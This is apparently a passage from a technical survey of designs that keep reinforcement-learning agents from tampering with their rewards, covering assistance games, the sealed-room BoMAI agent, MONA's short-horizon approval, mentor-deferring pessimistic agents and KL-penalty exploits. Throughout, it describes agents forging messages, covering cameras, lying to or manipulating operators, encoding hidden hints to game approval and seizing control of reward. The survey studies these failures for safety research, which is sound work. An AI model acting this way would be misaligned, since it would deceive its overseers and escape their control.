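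The path is now $A_1 \to \Theta^O_2 \to O_2 \to R_2$, where $O_2$ is the observation and $\Theta^O_2$ describes how the observation depends on the real positions of the diamonds. Planning with the current reward function doesn't remove this path, because the agent would apply that function to a false observation.

Everitt and colleagues point out that a reward function with access to the whole history could always prevent this kind of tampering in principle, if some policy reliably does the task. In the grid, such a function could give reward only if the agent takes one step up, goes right and then stops. But designers who knew this sequence could program it directly and wouldn't need a learning agent.

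A more useful remedy is to calculate the reward from what the agent believes, following Hibbard's proposal to define utility over a model of the world. This removes the direct arrow $O_2 \to R_2$ and puts the agent's belief between the observation and the reward. An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens can still believe that the diamond is where it was. As with the stored numbers, the agent should plan with its current model and ignore the effect of later changes to that model, because otherwise it may try to prevent them.

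The reward function then has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent may look for beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's model also has to represent the diamonds. In the grid, representing them helps it predict what the agent will see, because the pictures can come off and the diamonds' real positions then affect the observations. If the observations never revealed whether the task was complete, the agent's beliefs wouldn't either.

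### Assistance games

An assistance game does not use a stored reward function. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes it as a game in which an assistant and a user act in the same environment and share a reward function, which the assistant is uncertain about at first. The assistant learns what the user wants from the user's actions. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) traces such games to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 proposal.

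In the diagram, the reward now depends on the state and the user's real goal, and the agent can't alter that goal. The user's signals affect the reward only by informing the agent's later actions. Under assumptions similar to those for the stored numbers, the agent's only reason to influence these signals is to make them more informative. *AssistanceZero* claims that assistance games remove incentives for deception. Everitt and colleagues are more cautious, and mention that an agent could forcefully interrogate the user for information.

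When Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2017, researchers were already arguing informally about whether an agent under this scheme would corrupt its evidence. Some held that it had no incentive to, because it wants to know the truth. Others replied that, like a reward maximiser, it sees only a signal derived from the true reward and so must be equally vulnerable.

Everitt and colleagues give an example with two rooms in which a faulty camera misleads the agent. Whenever the agent lets the person decide in the second room, the camera shows her choosing to stay, but half the time they end up in the first room anyway. Perhaps she wants to stay and often fails, or perhaps she wants to leave, often fails, and the camera shows her choice wrongly. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the agent thinks a faulty camera is less likely, it concludes that she prefers the second room and stays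 there for ever. The agent didn't create the fault, so the example shows a mistake rather than an incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues also note that they needed a more elaborate construction than for a reward maximiser, which may mean that assistants are less vulnerable.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the incentive also returns, because information about a goal still has to reach the agent through some channel. The sandwich drone, for example, has to find out whether you want your sandwich at home or at work. It may believe that it should do what you want, or that it should do whatever a message under your name says, and so far these have always been the same. If it believes the second, it can send itself a message that reads "at work", where it always delivers successfully.

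One could reply that this argument models human signals too crudely. A common model treats each signal as the roughly rational choice of a person pursuing a goal, but Everitt and colleagues point out that signals the agent has tampered with may not fit this model. A better model includes forgery as a possible cause of a message. Under that model, a forged message is as uninformative as the answer to a leading question, and sending one is worth only 0.4, compared with 0.7 for asking an honest question.

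The reply works if the drone is certain that it should satisfy your wishes. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the other view, that it should satisfy the message. Forging is then worth $p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0.4$, which is more than 0.7 when $p$ is above one half. This threshold is much higher than the 2.3 per cent at which the reward maximiser in the earlier example was willing to test its camera model. That agent could hold up a piece of paper and see what reward it got. The drone never receives a reward that would show which view was right, so if the two views make the same predictions about everything it can observe, no experiment will change $p$.

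The designers therefore have to get $p$ right themselves. Everitt and colleagues make a similar point about the whole model that connects signals to goals. The agent never observes the true goal or the resulting rewards, so it can't learn this connection from data, and someone has to specify it. Designers can answer Cohen and colleagues if they can describe a genuine human signal precisely enough, but the ambiguity returns if they leave the agent to work out what the signals are about.

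Everitt and colleagues also discuss a design that avoids having to specify this connection. The agent can use what it has learned about cause and effect to estimate what reward function the user would have given it if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as going to the user and staying there. Forging a message wouldn't change that reward function, because the harmless policy never forges anything. But the agent may ignore a correction that the user would never have made under the harmless policy, for instance a correction made in response to something the agent did that the harmless policy would not have done.

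## Limiting how far ahead the agent cares

Designers can also leave the reward unchanged and shorten the period over which the agent adds it up. An agent with an *episodic* objective works in episodes of $m$ steps and maximises only the rewards of the current episode. A fully *myopic* agent counts only the reward for its next action.

Suppose honest work earns 0.7 per step, while taking control of the reward earns nothing for $k$ steps and then 1 per step. Over an episode of $m$ steps, honest work earns $0.7m$ and the takeover earns $m-k$, so the takeover earns more only if $k < 0.3m$. In an episode of 20 steps, the agent would have to finish the takeover in fewer than six. A takeover that needs 1,000 steps would earn more only in an episode of more than 3,333. An agent that counts only the reward within an episode gains little from lasting power, because most of the benefits come after the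 episode ends.

A short horizon isn't enough on its own, because an agent can sometimes tamper with its reward in a single step, for example by holding a piece of paper in front of a camera. The agent might also try to have its reward changed after the episode ends. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that tricks a person into starting a process that later alters the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. If the agent believes its reward is whatever this cell eventually contains, it has a reason to influence events long after the episode is over.

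### An agent in a closed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter designed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that combines a short horizon with physical isolation. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent's actions are short texts on a screen, and the operator replies with a text and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the door opens only after the agent has received a reward of 0 and an empty observation for every remaining step of the episode. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode.

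The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then the agent has received all its rewards for the episode. The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter rely on the room for safety, not the operator, so the room must let no information out. They sketch a glass box surrounded by two concrete shells, with a near-vacuum inside each shell. If the pressure rises, the computer's memory is erased and explosives destroy everything. The operator types by blocking laser beams.

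Like Mentee, BoMAI leaves exploration to a mentor and asks for help less often as it has less to learn. The mentor, a second person, chooses all the actions in some episodes. In the other episodes, BoMAI picks the model of the world that is most probable given its history, and maximises the episode's expected reward according to that model. AIXI instead averages over all its models, so even an improbable one can affect its choice.

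### The capability result

BoMAI's capability theorems closely resemble Mentee's. If the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its prior has finite entropy (finite uncertainty), then the probability of exploration goes to zero with probability 1, and

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\Big[V^{\mathrm{BoMAI}}_{\mu}(h_{<i}) - V^{\mathrm{mentor}}_{\mu}(h_{<i})\Big] \ge 0 .$$

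Here $V$ is the expected total reward in episode $i$, and $h_{<i}$ is the history before it. In the long run, BoMAI therefore earns at least as much as the mentor would, up to an error that shrinks to zero. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call this human-level intelligence, although the standard is low if the mentor is bad at the task. They expect BoMAI to do far better than people because it draws the best possible conclusions from what it sees, but they don't prove this.

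### A penalty on memory

The capability result doesn't depend on the room, and it would also hold for an agent with plans for the outside world. To be safe, BoMAI has to learn that such plans are useless. It can explain its rewards with an *operator model*, in which the reward is what the operator enters, or with a *memory model*, in which the reward is what the memory cell finally contains. As with the box and camera models earlier, BoMAI can't tell the two apart from experience as long as nobody has tampered with the cell, so the prior has to favour the operator model.

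BoMAI's prior does this by limiting how much memory a model can use during an episode. Each model is a program that runs in two phases. Between episodes it has unlimited memory but can't output anything. During an episode it has to produce the observations and rewards using only $\ell$ memory cells. Its prior weight is

$$w = v\,\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1,$$

where $v$ depends on the program and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty.

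The operator model can track only the room during an episode and compute what happened elsewhere once the episode is over. The memory model can't output the reward until it has predicted what the operator will do after leaving the room, so it has to fit part of the outside world into its $\ell$ cells. If this takes 100 extra cells, a $\beta$ of 0.9 reduces the memory model's weight by a factor of about 38,000, and a $\beta$ of 0.5 reduces it by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

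### The safety result

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call a model *benign* if the rewards it predicts for an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode influence. Their safety theorem keeps the assumptions that the true environment is among the hypotheses and that the prior has finite entropy. It adds two more:

- Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. They call this the Space Requirements Assumption, and it is plausible only if the room really keeps information in.
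- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the agent.

The theorem then states that

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P\big(\text{from some episode on, every model BoMAI selects is benign}\big) = 1 .$$

The proof has four steps.

1. With probability 1, the selected model eventually predicts the results of the agent's own behaviour as accurately as we like.
2. By the Space Requirements Assumption, a model this accurate uses more memory than the true model unless it is benign.
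3. Now combine all the models that use more memory than the true one. If the true model starts with more than $c$ times their total weight, the probability that they overtake it again and again for ever is below $1/c$. A smaller $\beta$ makes $c$ larger.
4. With probability above $1-1/c$, the selected model therefore eventually uses no more memory than the true one. By step 2, it must be benign.

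The theorem doesn't specify how small $\beta$ has to be, but we can estimate it from step 3. With the weights above, $c$ is about $v/\beta$, where $v$ is the true model's. If the true model's program has 100 bits, so that $v = 2^{-100}$, a guarantee of 99.9 per cent requires a $\beta$ of about $2^{-110}$. Each extra memory cell then lowers a model's weight as much as 110 extra bits of program would. If the true model needs a million more cells than a crude rival, the evidence has to favour it by a factor of about $2^{110{,}000{,}000}$ before BoMAI selects it. A stronger guarantee of eventual safety therefore makes the agent slower to learn. The designers also can't calculate the right $\beta$, because they don't know $v$.

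### Objections to the assumptions

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is thin, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter claim only that the assumption can be tested. They looked at ten simulated control tasks and identified the smallest neural network among the better-performing agents for each. The widest layer had 20 units in a task with two state variables and 1,600 in one with 24, but only 400 in another task with 24. These networks also mostly choose actions rather than model a world.

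A reader of an early draft, which penalised computing time, objected that simulating the outside world might also help a benign model. Predicting what the operator will do after leaving, for example, could help the model understand the operator's mind and so predict the rewards. The memory model would then need nothing extra. Cohen replied that the argument fails only if the simulation is perfectly useful, so that no faster calculation would predict the rewards as well. The same exchange applies to a penalty on memory. Cohen's reply is reasonable, but it relies on an intuition about programs that nobody has written.

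The early draft's penalty on computing time had a more serious flaw. A model could calculate its predictions for a huge number of episodes in advance and store them in a table, so the penalty would have no effect until the table ran out. Cohen conceded this, and the published version uses a different prior.

Critics also worried about models that contain an intelligent agent. The agent might predict accurately for a long time to gain BoMAI's trust, and then make false predictions to manipulate it. Each false prediction lowers the model's weight, so this can happen only a finite number of times. That satisfies the theorem, but even one manipulation could be a disaster. Cohen argued that "predict accurately, then deceive" takes longer to describe than "predict accurately". The critics answered that describing a reasoner who would invent a good method of prediction may take fewer bits than describing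 the method itself. Cohen put the chance that such models would dominate under the draft's prior at about one in five, which he considered very high.

Another critic questioned whether the theorem needs a special prior. If BoMAI believed the memory model and tried to have its stored reward changed, each failed attempt would be evidence against that model. After enough failures BoMAI would stop trying, so it would be unambitious in the limit even without the penalty. Cohen answered that he wanted an agent that rejects such models without first acting on them. The penalty makes this more likely, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because the theorem allows any finite number of dangerous episodes.

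### Before the limit

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter offer only an informal argument about those early episodes. They expect BoMAI, especially while the mentor is in control, to learn quickly that it gets no more reward once the door opens. It should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there.

This is a good argument that the agent won't plan to earn more reward after the door opens. It is weaker against the memory model, in which later events change a reward the operator has already given. We also couldn't tell from the agent's good behaviour whether the dangerous period was over.

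### What an episodic agent cannot do

BoMAI has no incentive to give advice that works, because the operator rewards it before anyone can try the advice. It has an incentive to be correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer. If a researcher asks for a cancer treatment, BoMAI will propose the most convincing one. The researcher can test it outside and return for another episode, but the results can't change the earlier reward.

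Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter suggest using the next episode to ask BoMAI for the best argument that its proposal will fail. A critic pointed out that BoMAI would choose this argument, too, to convince the operator. The operator would then need a reply to it, a reply to that reply, and so on through a rapidly growing tree of arguments.

The rule about the door can give BoMAI a reason to lie. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the agent truthfully says yes, the operator will leave and the agent will get 0 reward for the remaining steps, so it does better to say no. Cohen accepted that giving a single reward that ends the episode would reduce this problem.

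The agent may also try to manipulate the operator into giving a high reward. The operator might then leave the room with a harmful and very persuasive idea, even if the agent never aimed to spread it. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, since nothing in the agent's objective selects for it. The agent might also try blackmail, but Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter note that the operator could defeat a threat by doing nothing outside the room.

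### Short horizons with long-term approval

The obvious way to get more useful work from an episodic agent is to lengthen its episodes. If an episode lasted until the end of a medical trial, the operator could reward a treatment that worked. But the agent would then gain from influencing the trial, the doctors and the records. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the horizon short and letting an overseer supply the foresight. At each step, the agent maximises only

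$$r^{I} + r^{A},$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In a causal influence diagram, no path then leads from the action through later states to a reward that counts. The agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its present action, so the method doesn't prevent reward hacking that takes only one step.

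One of their tests uses a small grid where the agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in both boxes and collect the reward twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports these results:

| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
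| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Short horizon, exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| Short horizon, learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows, which come from data released with the original experiment, support the claim that a short horizon removes the incentive to block the camera. However, the exact approval assumes an overseer who can already tell how useful each step is for the intended behaviour. In the third row, Heath replaced this overseer with simple learned classifiers. That agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and usually failed at the task, so its lack of hacking is weak evidence of safety.

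Farquhar and colleagues also found that longer horizons made hacking more likely in the grid. But when they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Designers with a poor overseer are therefore under pressure to lengthen the horizon, even though they are the least able to notice hacking.

Judging an agent's actions by their results isn't a safe substitute for judging them with foresight. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, and cash flow 70 per cent of the time. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing the approval for each rewritten text on the decision a fixed copy of a model made from it. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries,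 even though it was optimising only one step.

Approval therefore has to depend on what the overseer expects, which limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can see. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo made a move that top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained on their approval would probably never have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using the method on the systems of early 2025, because they thought that those systems posed limited risks and that developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it caused catastrophic harm.

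## Pessimism and deference to a mentor

MONA needs an overseer's opinion of every action. Mentee, the agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, asks for help less and less often, but it can still fall into a trap when it acts on its own. Michael Cohen and several co-authors have tried to prevent this with pessimism. When the agent's models disagree about how good an action is, the agent uses the low estimates, so it tends to avoid what it doesn't yet understand, even if nobody has told it what the danger is.

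### Planning for the worst plausible model

Designers could simply forbid all bad outcomes if they could list them. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, assume that in a complex world they can't. Their agent ranks its models of the world by current weight and takes them from the top until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy whose worst value in this set $\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t$ is highest:

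$$\pi^{\beta} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) .$$

The Choquet integral is also pessimistic, but only about probability that a model leaves unassigned, whereas this agent uses the most pessimistic of several complete models.

In the two-door example, suppose the pessimistic agent gives the good world a weight of 0.6 and uses $\beta = 0.95$. Both worlds are then in its set, so it values the right door at 0 and takes the left door's certain 0.5. AIXI and Mentee would go right. The pessimistic agent would go right only if the good world's weight rose above 0.95, because the trap world would then drop out of the set.

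An agent like this never discovers a better door by itself, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It calculates the value $X$ that this mentor would get in this world and compares it with its own worst-case value $Y$. If $X > Y + Z$, where $Z$ is a positive random number, the mentor chooses the action. Suppose the two-door agent thinks there is an even chance that the mentor always goes right, and $Z$ is uniform between 0 and 2. The agent defers only if it draws the good world (probability 0.6) and a mentor who goes right (probability 0.5), and $Z$ is below $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$ (probability 0.2). It therefore defers in 6 per cent of steps. If the mentor keeps going left, this figure falls towards zero.

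The mentor also takes over whenever $Y = 0$, which means that every policy might earn nothing. Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards stay above some small positive number, so that this happens only finitely often.

If the true environment and the mentor's true policy are among the agent's hypotheses, the agent has the same two performance guarantees as Mentee: it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and it asks the mentor less and less. This is because the predictions of all the models in the set eventually agree about what happens under policies the agent keeps seeing. The worst-case value of acting like the mentor then rises to its true value, and the agent can choose a different policy only if that policy's worst case is at least as good. The theorems don't specify how long this takes.

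### Events without precedent

The safety theorem concerns an event $E$, which is any set of histories, each ending in an action, that a program can recognise within chosen limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent is never the first to cause $E$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w_\mu},$$

where $w_\mu$ is the prior weight of the true environment $\mu$, and $c_E$ becomes smaller the longer it takes to describe $E$.

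The proof uses an environment $\mu_E$ that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until $E$ happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. This environment provides the protection against $E$. Leike and Hutter used the same device for the dogmatic prior, to show how badly a prior can mislead an agent.

1. Until $E$ happens, $\mu$ and $\mu_E$ make the same predictions, so the weight of $\mu_E$ stays at $c_E$ times the weight of $\mu$.
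2. The weight of the true environment rarely falls far. The probability that it ever drops to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$.
3. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ therefore stays in the agent's set until $E$ happens, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent does something else or, if everything else is also worth 0, hands over to the mentor.

The agent's set may need to cover almost all of the total weight. Suppose the true environment has a 100-bit description and recognising $E$ takes 20 more bits. For a 99 per cent guarantee, the set can leave out only about $7.5 \times 10^{-39}$ of the total weight. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long initial period and then using the agent's updated weights as its prior. Even if this raises the weight of the true environment to one half, the set can still leave out only about 5 parts in a billion.

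One possible event is "the agent does something the mentor would never do". If a program can recognise such actions within the limits, the probability that the agent ever takes one goes to zero as $\beta$ approaches 1. But the agent can still behave differently from the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads brings a reward of 1 while tails brings 1/2. For every $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

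This example also reveals a limitation. An agent can bring an event within one step of happening, and the mentor can then take that step, even if the mentor would almost never have caused the event alone. Let $E$ be the moment when an outside observer becomes 99 per cent sure that the choices are biased towards heads. Cohen and Hutter prove that $E$ happens with probability 1. Their safety theorem implies that, for $\beta$ close to 1, the agent almost certainly doesn't take the action that first convinces the observer, so in most cases one of the mentor's own coin flips must do it.

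Pessimism may also discourage reward tampering, although Cohen and Hutter offer only an informal argument for this. In the earlier example, a reward maximiser covered its camera as a test because it averaged the test's value over the camera model and the box model. A pessimistic agent with both models in its set uses only the lower value, which is 0.693 under the box model. Honest work is worth 0.7, so the agent keeps working. This protection ends if the box model is refuted, for example when a leaf lands on the lens and changes the reward but not the display.

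### An imitator that cannot rule things out

Developers of language models commonly use a related precaution. They first train a base model to predict human text, then train it further with reinforcement learning while penalising it for departing from the base model. The penalty is usually based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, b) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{b(a)} .$$

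This is how much evidence, on average, we get from watching $\pi$ act that the actions come from $\pi$ and not from the base policy $b$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. If an action has probability zero under $b$, any policy with a finite KL divergence from $b$ must give it probability zero too.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this precaution becomes unreliable when the base policy is only a learned imitation of the people we trust. Suppose a person never opens a certain valve, but the imitator has too little data to rule this out and gives opening it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator still predicts the person very well, with a divergence of only 0.001 nats. But the agent's budget limits only its divergence from the imitator, so an agent that always opens the valve at that moment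 uses just $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

Their main theorem makes this precise for an imitator that predicts people with the universal prior. Suppose an event $E$ has just happened for the first time. For any target value $v$ below the best possible value, some policy achieves more than $v$ and diverges from the imitator, over the agent's whole remaining life, by at most about

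$$K(U) + K(E) + K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big) + d \;\text{ bits.}$$

$K(U)$ is the length of the shortest program for the agent's utility function, which is very short if the function just adds up rewards. The constant $d$ covers the code for planning and Bayes' rule. The remaining term is the complexity of a product: the target value times the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. The program needs this product to find the policy. The term can grow with the history, but only slowly. If the history had probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, choosing the target value so that the product is a power of one half gets within a factor of two of the best value, and specifying that product takes roughly 30 bits.

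The proof again uses hypotheses that change after $E$. For every model of the person, there is another that is identical until $E$ and then follows the high-reward policy. It is longer only by the number of bits in the formula, and both models fit the evidence so far equally well. The imitator therefore has to give this switch some probability, which the agent can exploit. If the formula comes to 100 bits, the switch uses 69 nats, which is less than 0.0001 nats per action over a million actions.

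More data about the person barely helps, because it rules out a switch only at events that have already happened, and there is always another simple event that has not yet happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The theorem shows that a high-reward policy needs only a small budget. Whether such a policy is harmful depends on the separate argument that near-maximal reward requires taking control of the reward. If it does, a maximiser with a large enough budget can wait for something new to happen and then do what no person in its training data would have done.

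### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained to predict text. The model wrote a student's lines in a conversation and also served as the base policy. An agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's lines. It received a reward between 0 and 1 for each of the student's replies, based on how positive an automatic sentiment model judged the reply to be. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (pieces of words), and the agent's design limited its total divergence from the base policy to 10 or 20 nats.

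With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget at the start to establish a pattern of silence between teacher and student. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and short turns left room for more replies. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing the pattern used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing with moderate success. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the teacher played by the unmodified base model to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent of the time.

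A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in about one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that a teacher would repeatedly say nothing in even this share of real teaching conversations. They also lengthened the conversations without raising the budget, which lowers the divergence per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and increased with 20. Developers who look only at the divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

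The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator to a simple pattern with little KL divergence. The theorem also requires that the highest-reward policies are simple because they maximise reward. The experiment doesn't confirm this, since silence is simple for other reasons. The evidence also comes from a few training runs with one base model and one crude reward. One of the four 10-nat runs was left out because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

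### Doing only what the mentor surely might do

Instead of averaging its models of the person, an imitator can use the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to each action. Cohen and colleagues take this design from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the probability that remains. Here is an invented example with two equally plausible models:

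| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Take control | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 0.2 |

An agent that has to stay close to the average can take control while diverging from it by only about 3 nats. If it has to stay close to the minimum instead, no finite limit on divergence is loose enough to let it take control.

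If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the minimum is never higher than the probability under that model. Any policy within budget relative to this imitator is then also within budget relative to the person. The designers can make the probability that the true model ever leaves the set as small as they like by lowering the weight a model needs to be included.

Requests for help become rare, but they may never end. The theorem guarantees only that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition and would produce about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The imitator is also impossible to run as defined, and nobody had a practical approximation when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a start, but they are reluctant to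 recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent, from April 2026, returns to a maximiser that learns about its environment and adds a simpler form of pessimism. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments with rewards as low as $-L$, for some large $L$ chosen by the designers. The agent averages over all its models, as AIXI does, instead of searching for the worst model in a set. Because $L$ is large, even improbable disasters affect the average.

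In the two-door example, suppose the agent believes that the trap gives a reward of $-L$ forever instead of 0. With $L$ at one million, it goes left unless the probability of the trap is below about 4 in 10 million, whereas AIXI takes the other door whenever that probability is below 4/9. The name refers to pay so good that an employee won't risk leaving. The agent likewise could lose more by trying something new than it could gain.

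One of several mentors takes over in two situations. The first is a safety override, which applies when the highest value the agent can expect, $V^{*}_{\xi}(h_{<t})$, is $-1$ or less. True rewards are never negative, so the agent can make such a prediction only if it gives weight to a disaster that will not occur. If $L$ is one million, a probability of 2 in a million that every future reward will be $-L$ is enough to trigger the override, whatever else the agent expects. The override matters when no action looks safe, since otherwise the agent chooses a familiar one.

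The second situation is exploration. At step $t$, with probability $t^{-1/3}$, the agent picks a mentor at random and gives that mentor control for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps. At all other times, the *optimising policy* takes the action with the highest expected value.

Exploration becomes rare slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and no safety overrides, mentors would explore about 70 per cent of the time around step one million, 26 per cent around step one billion and 4 per cent around step one trillion.

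### The regret bound

Ebtekar and Cohen measure the agent's shortfall at each step, which is how much more value the best mentor would get from the same position. If the true environment is among the hypotheses, the squared shortfalls over the first $T$ steps have an expected sum of at most order

$$T^{2/3} \ln T .$$

This grows more slowly than $T$, so the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The result for the 2020 agent covered only the limit. Cohen and Hutter's earlier objection, that traps rule out regret bounds in general environments, still holds. The new bound avoids it by comparing the agent with mentors who start from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent already in a trap can have a shortfall of zero.

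The bound is weak for realistic numbers of steps. One of its terms is

$$\frac{4(L+2)^2}{\epsilon^2}\, T^{2/3} \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the probability of picking the mentor in question. Suppose there is a single mentor, $L$ is one million and the true environment has prior weight $2^{-100}$. The bound then falls below $T$, the largest total possible, only after about $2 \times 10^{43}$ steps. The agent may learn much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

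### Stopping complexity

The safety result depends on how easily a program can single out the present moment. The *stopping complexity* $K_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and stops exactly at the end of $h$, without looking any further. It is low at the moment the right door first opens, because "stop when the right door first opens" is a short program. Most moments in a long and uneventful life have no such short description, so the program has to contain something like the exact step number.

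Ebtekar and Cohen also use the *stopping probability* $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$, the probability that a program of random bits stops exactly at $h$. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}(h)}$. A program can stop only once, so the stopping probabilities of all the moments in one history add up to at most 1. Few moments in a history can therefore be easy to single out. For example, at most 1,000 can have a stopping probability of 0.001 or more.

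If a program of $K(E)$ bits can recognise an event $E$, then the first time $E$ happens has a stopping complexity of at most $K(E)$ plus a constant. This bound makes it possible to identify novelty without a list of dangers.

### Why the optimiser never goes first

The proof combines two programs. The first, $p$, is any program that fits the history and generates observations and rewards. The second, $q$, reads the history as it unfolds and eventually stops. A short program of $i$ bits runs them together, passing on the output of $p$ until $q$ stops and giving a reward of $-L$ from then on. Every such combination is a possible environment in the universal prior.

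Up to the present moment, the combined program makes the same predictions as $p$, so experience can't have refuted it. If we add up all the programs $q$ that stop exactly now, the agent has to give at least probability

$$2^{-i}\, M_{\text{stop}}(h)$$

to the possibility that every reward from now on will be $-L$. In every other case its value is at most 1. Altogether,

$$V^{*}_{\xi}(h) \;\le\; 1 - (L+1)\, 2^{-i} M_{\text{stop}}(h) .$$

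The right-hand side is $-1$ or less as soon as $M_{\text{stop}}(h) \ge 2^{i+1}/(L+1)$, and a mentor then takes over.

The same calculation applies to a history extended by an action that the agent is considering. If the action would create a moment that is too easy to single out, it has a value of $-1$ or less. But the optimising policy acts only when its best action has a value above $-1$, and it takes that best action. It therefore never takes an action that crosses the line. In terms of events, there is a constant $C$ such that if

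$$L \ge 2^{K(E) + C},$$

the optimising policy never triggers $E$ until a mentor has done so.

The 2020 theorem holds only with high probability, and only if the true environment is among the hypotheses. The new safety theorem has neither limitation, because it follows from how the agent calculates value after any history. Only the performance results depend on the true environment.

If something in the environment causes $E$ without the agent's help, the agent hands over at the next step, and the mentor can take precautions or shut the agent down. The theorem guarantees this handover only for a limited time, though. "Ten steps after $E$" is also a short description, but "48,611 steps after $E$" is longer, and eventually the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimising policy won't act.

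### The price of a large penalty

A larger $L$ protects against more complicated events but may also make the agent hand over more often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the safety override applies is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu} .$$

We can see where this comes from by taking $L$ to be one million, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $w_\mu = 2^{-100}$. To predict a value of $-1$, the agent has to expect negative rewards with a probability of at least one in a million. When they don't arrive, the models that predicted them lose weight, which provides at least a millionth of a nat of evidence. The mixture can lose at most $\ln 2^{100} \approx 69$ nats to the true environment before it predicts correctly, which allows 69 million such mistakes. Some of the predicted negative rewards lie many steps ahead, so the agent can repeat a prediction before it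 is refuted, which adds a factor of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$. Multiplying the two gives about 7 billion steps.

| $K(E) + C$ | Smallest $L$ | Bound on steps with a safety override |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | $1.0 \times 10^{6}$ | $7.3 \times 10^{9}$ |
| 30 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{9}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 50 bits | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $7.8 \times 10^{18}$ |
| 100 bits | $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{33}$ |

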